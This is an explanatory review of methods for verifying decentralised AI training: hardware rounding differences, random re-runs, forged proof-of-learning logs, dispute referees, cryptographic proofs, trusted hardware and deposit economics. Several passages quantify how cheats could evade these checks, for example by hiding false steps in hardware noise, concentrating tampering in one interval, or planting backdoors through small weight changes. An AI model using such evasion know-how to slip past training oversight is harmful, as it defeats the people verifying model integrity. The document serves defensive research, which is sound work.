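If machine 1 sends −6 instead of 6, its owner may have flipped the sign on purpose. One faulty bit in its chip could also have flipped it, because computers store a number's sign in a single bit. Machine 2 receives the same message in both cases.

A checker can try to establish that a machine's result is wrong, then look for evidence of the cause, such as how often the machine makes errors. Even the first step is difficult, because two honest, working machines often give slightly different results for the same calculation.

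### Why honest machines disagree

GPUs store numbers with limited precision and round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a 16-bit format common in training, the largest number is 65,504, and the numbers just below it are 32 apart. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 0 and then 1. If the GPU adds the last two first, it rounds −65,503 back to −65,504 and the total is 0.

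Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) show in *Hawkeye* why the order of addition matters. They found that Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total and then adds the next eight, while the newer H100 adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. In one test, a calculation with an exact answer of 0.002 gave 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S. Karvonen and colleagues note that the order can also depend on how many texts a machine processes together.

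A checker that requires identical results would therefore flag honest participants as dishonest. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a trusted processor that checks gradients from an ordinary GPU, and concludes that requiring identical bits would stop every honest run.

Allowing a small difference avoids this, but lets a dishonest participant make small deliberate changes. Suppose the checker ignores errors of up to 0.001 in a weight at each step. Honest rounding errors are about as likely to be positive as negative, so over 10,000 steps they would typically add up to 0.1 at most (0.001 × √10,000). An attacker who always made the largest ignored error in the same direction could move the weight by 10. The remedy in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* is to check steps at random, without warning, and count every difference found against a fixed allowance for the whole run. Honest errors use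 up the allowance too, so it can't be very small.

*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a model, but it was designed for models that are answering questions. Badash and colleagues instead try to make the checker's results match the participant's exactly. Their program reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and it matched every bit in 100,000 random tests on small matrices. The checker has to know which GPU the participant used. The program covers three generations of Nvidia chips, and the team has not yet used it to check a whole model.

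### Re-running a sample

If checkers re-run a random share *q* of the steps, and a participant falsified *k* of them, the chance of re-running at least one false step is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

| False steps | 1% re-run | 5% re-run | 10% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against free-riders, who have to skip many steps to save much money. It should also work against an attacker who plants a backdoor through many small weight changes, if the checker repeats the weight updates. It works less well against the fast pipeline attacks that worry Dolatabadi and colleagues. If the checker re-ran 5% of steps, an attack with five false steps would go undetected 77% of the time. If a later check finds the tampering, the initiator still has to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering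 began.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampling method for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor saves the model every 2,000 steps and publishes a digital fingerprint of the saved copies. After that, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will re-run, so the contractor can't prepare them specially.

The committee repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of an interval. It then computes gradients on the same text for its own result and the contractor's, and compares them. Before the job, honest test runs on different GPUs show how large the differences normally are. Su and colleagues used ten types of GPU and set the limit at three times the largest normal differences.

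The method caught every contractor that left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used lower precision or altered the data. In a simulated job of a million steps, re-running 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the amount of computation. Saving the model every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

Long intervals make concentrated tampering harder to find. The committee re-runs 25 of the 500 intervals, so if 100 false steps were all in one interval, the committee would have a 5% chance of re-running them. If they were in 100 different intervals, it would have a more than 99% chance of re-running at least one.

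A pipeline is harder to sample because each stage's work depends on its neighbours. To repeat a step, the checker needs the stage's weights and the values that stage received. In Pluralis' run with 500 billion tokens, the compressed activations crossing one boundary would total about 100 terabytes, so the organisers would have to draw the sample soon after each step and delete the rest. Su and colleagues assume that the checkers are allowed to read the training data, which would rule out their method for a hospital's private records.

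### Logs that a cheat can forge

The method grew out of *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed that trainers keep a log of their model's intermediate states. A verifier can re-run any steps in the log and check that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones.

A cheat may be able to write a convincing log without doing the training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presents forged logs that usually had smaller errors and took less computation than the baselines in the same tests. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the original scheme had no formal security analysis, and a cheat can hide false steps within the normal noise of the hardware.

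One proposed repair fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, then tests whether the model has partly memorised the text it was supposed to have just seen. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the repair's designers tested it only against single attacks, not combinations. Organisers of a decentralised run usually fix the starting weights and assign the text anyway, so a forger has less freedom.

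Su and colleagues tested both ideas against an attacker who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give chosen wrong answers. With no check, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and the memorisation test did not lower that rate. Comparing weights prevented every attack when the checker examined single steps, but none when it examined intervals of 2,000 steps. The gradient comparison prevented every attack in both cases. A single distance between two sets of weights can be small even when a few weights have changed a lot, whereas the gradient comparison examines how the differences are distributed.

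### Recomputing only the disputed step

If two participants do the same work and get different results, a referee can find which result is wrong without repeating the whole job. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from Gensyn, develops this approach for machine learning.

Suppose two participants each run the same 8,000 training steps and report different final weights. They send the referee fingerprints of the model at 20 evenly spaced points, and the referee finds the first one that differs. Both then repeat only that section of 400 steps, with 20 new fingerprints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. Repeating those 20 steps in the same way narrows it to a single step. Each participant has then repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the work.

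Repeating the comparison within the step finds the first operation on which they disagree. If one participant says that 2 × 3 is 6 and the other says it is −6, the referee only has to do that multiplication. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

If at least one participant computed correctly, the referee will accept its result. If both are dishonest and submit the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. The organisers therefore have to find participants who are unlikely to work together, which is hard if one person can join under many names.

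The method also requires honest machines to produce identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. This slows training because the GPUs can do less work in parallel. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4. Since two participants each do all the work, the total computing would be about 3.3 times normal on A100s and 9.5 times normal on T4s.

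The referee can't tell why an operation gave the wrong answer, so an honest owner whose chip silently corrupts data would lose the dispute. The 2025 version of RepOps guaranteed identical results only when each participant used a single GPU, so a pipeline across many machines would need further work. It also used 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory of 16-bit ones.

### Proving the calculation

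With cryptographic proofs, the checker would not have to repeat any work, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation itself. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

Proving takes less time for LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving per step, or almost two days for 10,000 steps. Checking the final proof for the whole run took less than a fifth of a second.

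*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks the finished model instead of the training steps. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations would take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The team estimated these totals by adding up times from tests of separate operations on artificial data.

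This proof prevents a trainer from exaggerating the model's quality or swapping in another model. It doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights, so a model with a backdoor could pass if the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger. It also wouldn't identify which participant in a decentralised run caused a bad result.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can sign a statement identifying the program running in its sealed area, which is called attestation. Of the methods described here, only attestation gives evidence about the cause of an error. If the statement shows that a participant ran the approved program, a wrong result is more likely to come from a fault than from dishonesty by the owner.

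The statement does not prove that the arithmetic was right, since a faulty chip can run the correct program and still return a wrong number. It is also reliable only if the chip's protection holds. Su and colleagues warn that this protection depends on isolating the chip and preventing leaks through side channels, such as timing, and they cite recent work that found risks in AI systems running on trusted hardware. In an open run, the machine's owner also has physical access to it.

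Many participants will have GPUs without a sealed area. A trusted processor could check their work, as in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, but it would round differently from the GPU, so the check would have to allow for small differences.

### Deposits, bans and honest mistakes

Checks deter cheating only if being caught costs something. Many systems ask participants for a deposit, which they lose if they fail a check. Let *R* be the reward, *L* the deposit, *S* the money a cheat saves by skipping work, and *V* whatever else the cheat gains if nobody notices. If a check catches cheats with probability *p* and wrongly rejects honest work with probability η, Su and colleagues show that honesty pays better when

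(*p* − η)(*R* + *L*) > *S* + (1 − *p*)*V*.

Suppose the reward is $50, *S* is $30, *V* is zero and η is 0.5%. If the cheat falsifies 20 steps and the checkers re-run 5% of all steps, *p* is 64% and the reward alone would deter cheating. A saboteur might gain $10,000 by falsifying five steps, and the checkers would catch this only 23% of the time. Deterring the saboteur would take a deposit of about $35,000.

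The table gives Su and colleagues' figures for their own fine-tuning job, with intervals of 2,000 steps.

| Share re-run | Extra computing | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

These deposits equal about $24 divided by the share re-run, plus the committee's costs, so they appear to leave out false rejections. If 1% is re-run, an η of 0.5% would halve *p* − η and roughly double the deposit, before subtracting the reward.

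False rejections may also be more common than the 0.5% per job that Su and colleagues assume. When they reused a limit under different training conditions, it rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case, when the dataset changed. In their system, a contractor with one rejected interval loses the whole reward and part or all of the deposit. If errors are independent, an honest contractor with 25 checked intervals would fail 1.4% of the time at the average rate and 24% at the worst. A contractor whose chip had a permanent fault would fail almost every time.

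Some systems separate a first warning from a penalty. *EigenAI* (2026), which covers models that answer questions, describes light audits in which a few randomly chosen machines repeat an answer. A participant loses its deposit only after a formal challenge, in which at least two thirds of a committee must agree that the answer was wrong. SENTINEL also allows for occasional failures by counting violations. Organisers could also withhold payment for a wrong result immediately, but take the deposit only if the participant fails again on a different machine.

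Leniency also helps cheats. If Su and colleagues' committee required three failed intervals before imposing a penalty, the honest contractor's risk of being penalised would fall from 24% to about 0.3%. The committee would still catch a cheat who falsified 100 of the 500 intervals about 90% of the time, but a saboteur who needed to falsify only one or two would almost always escape.
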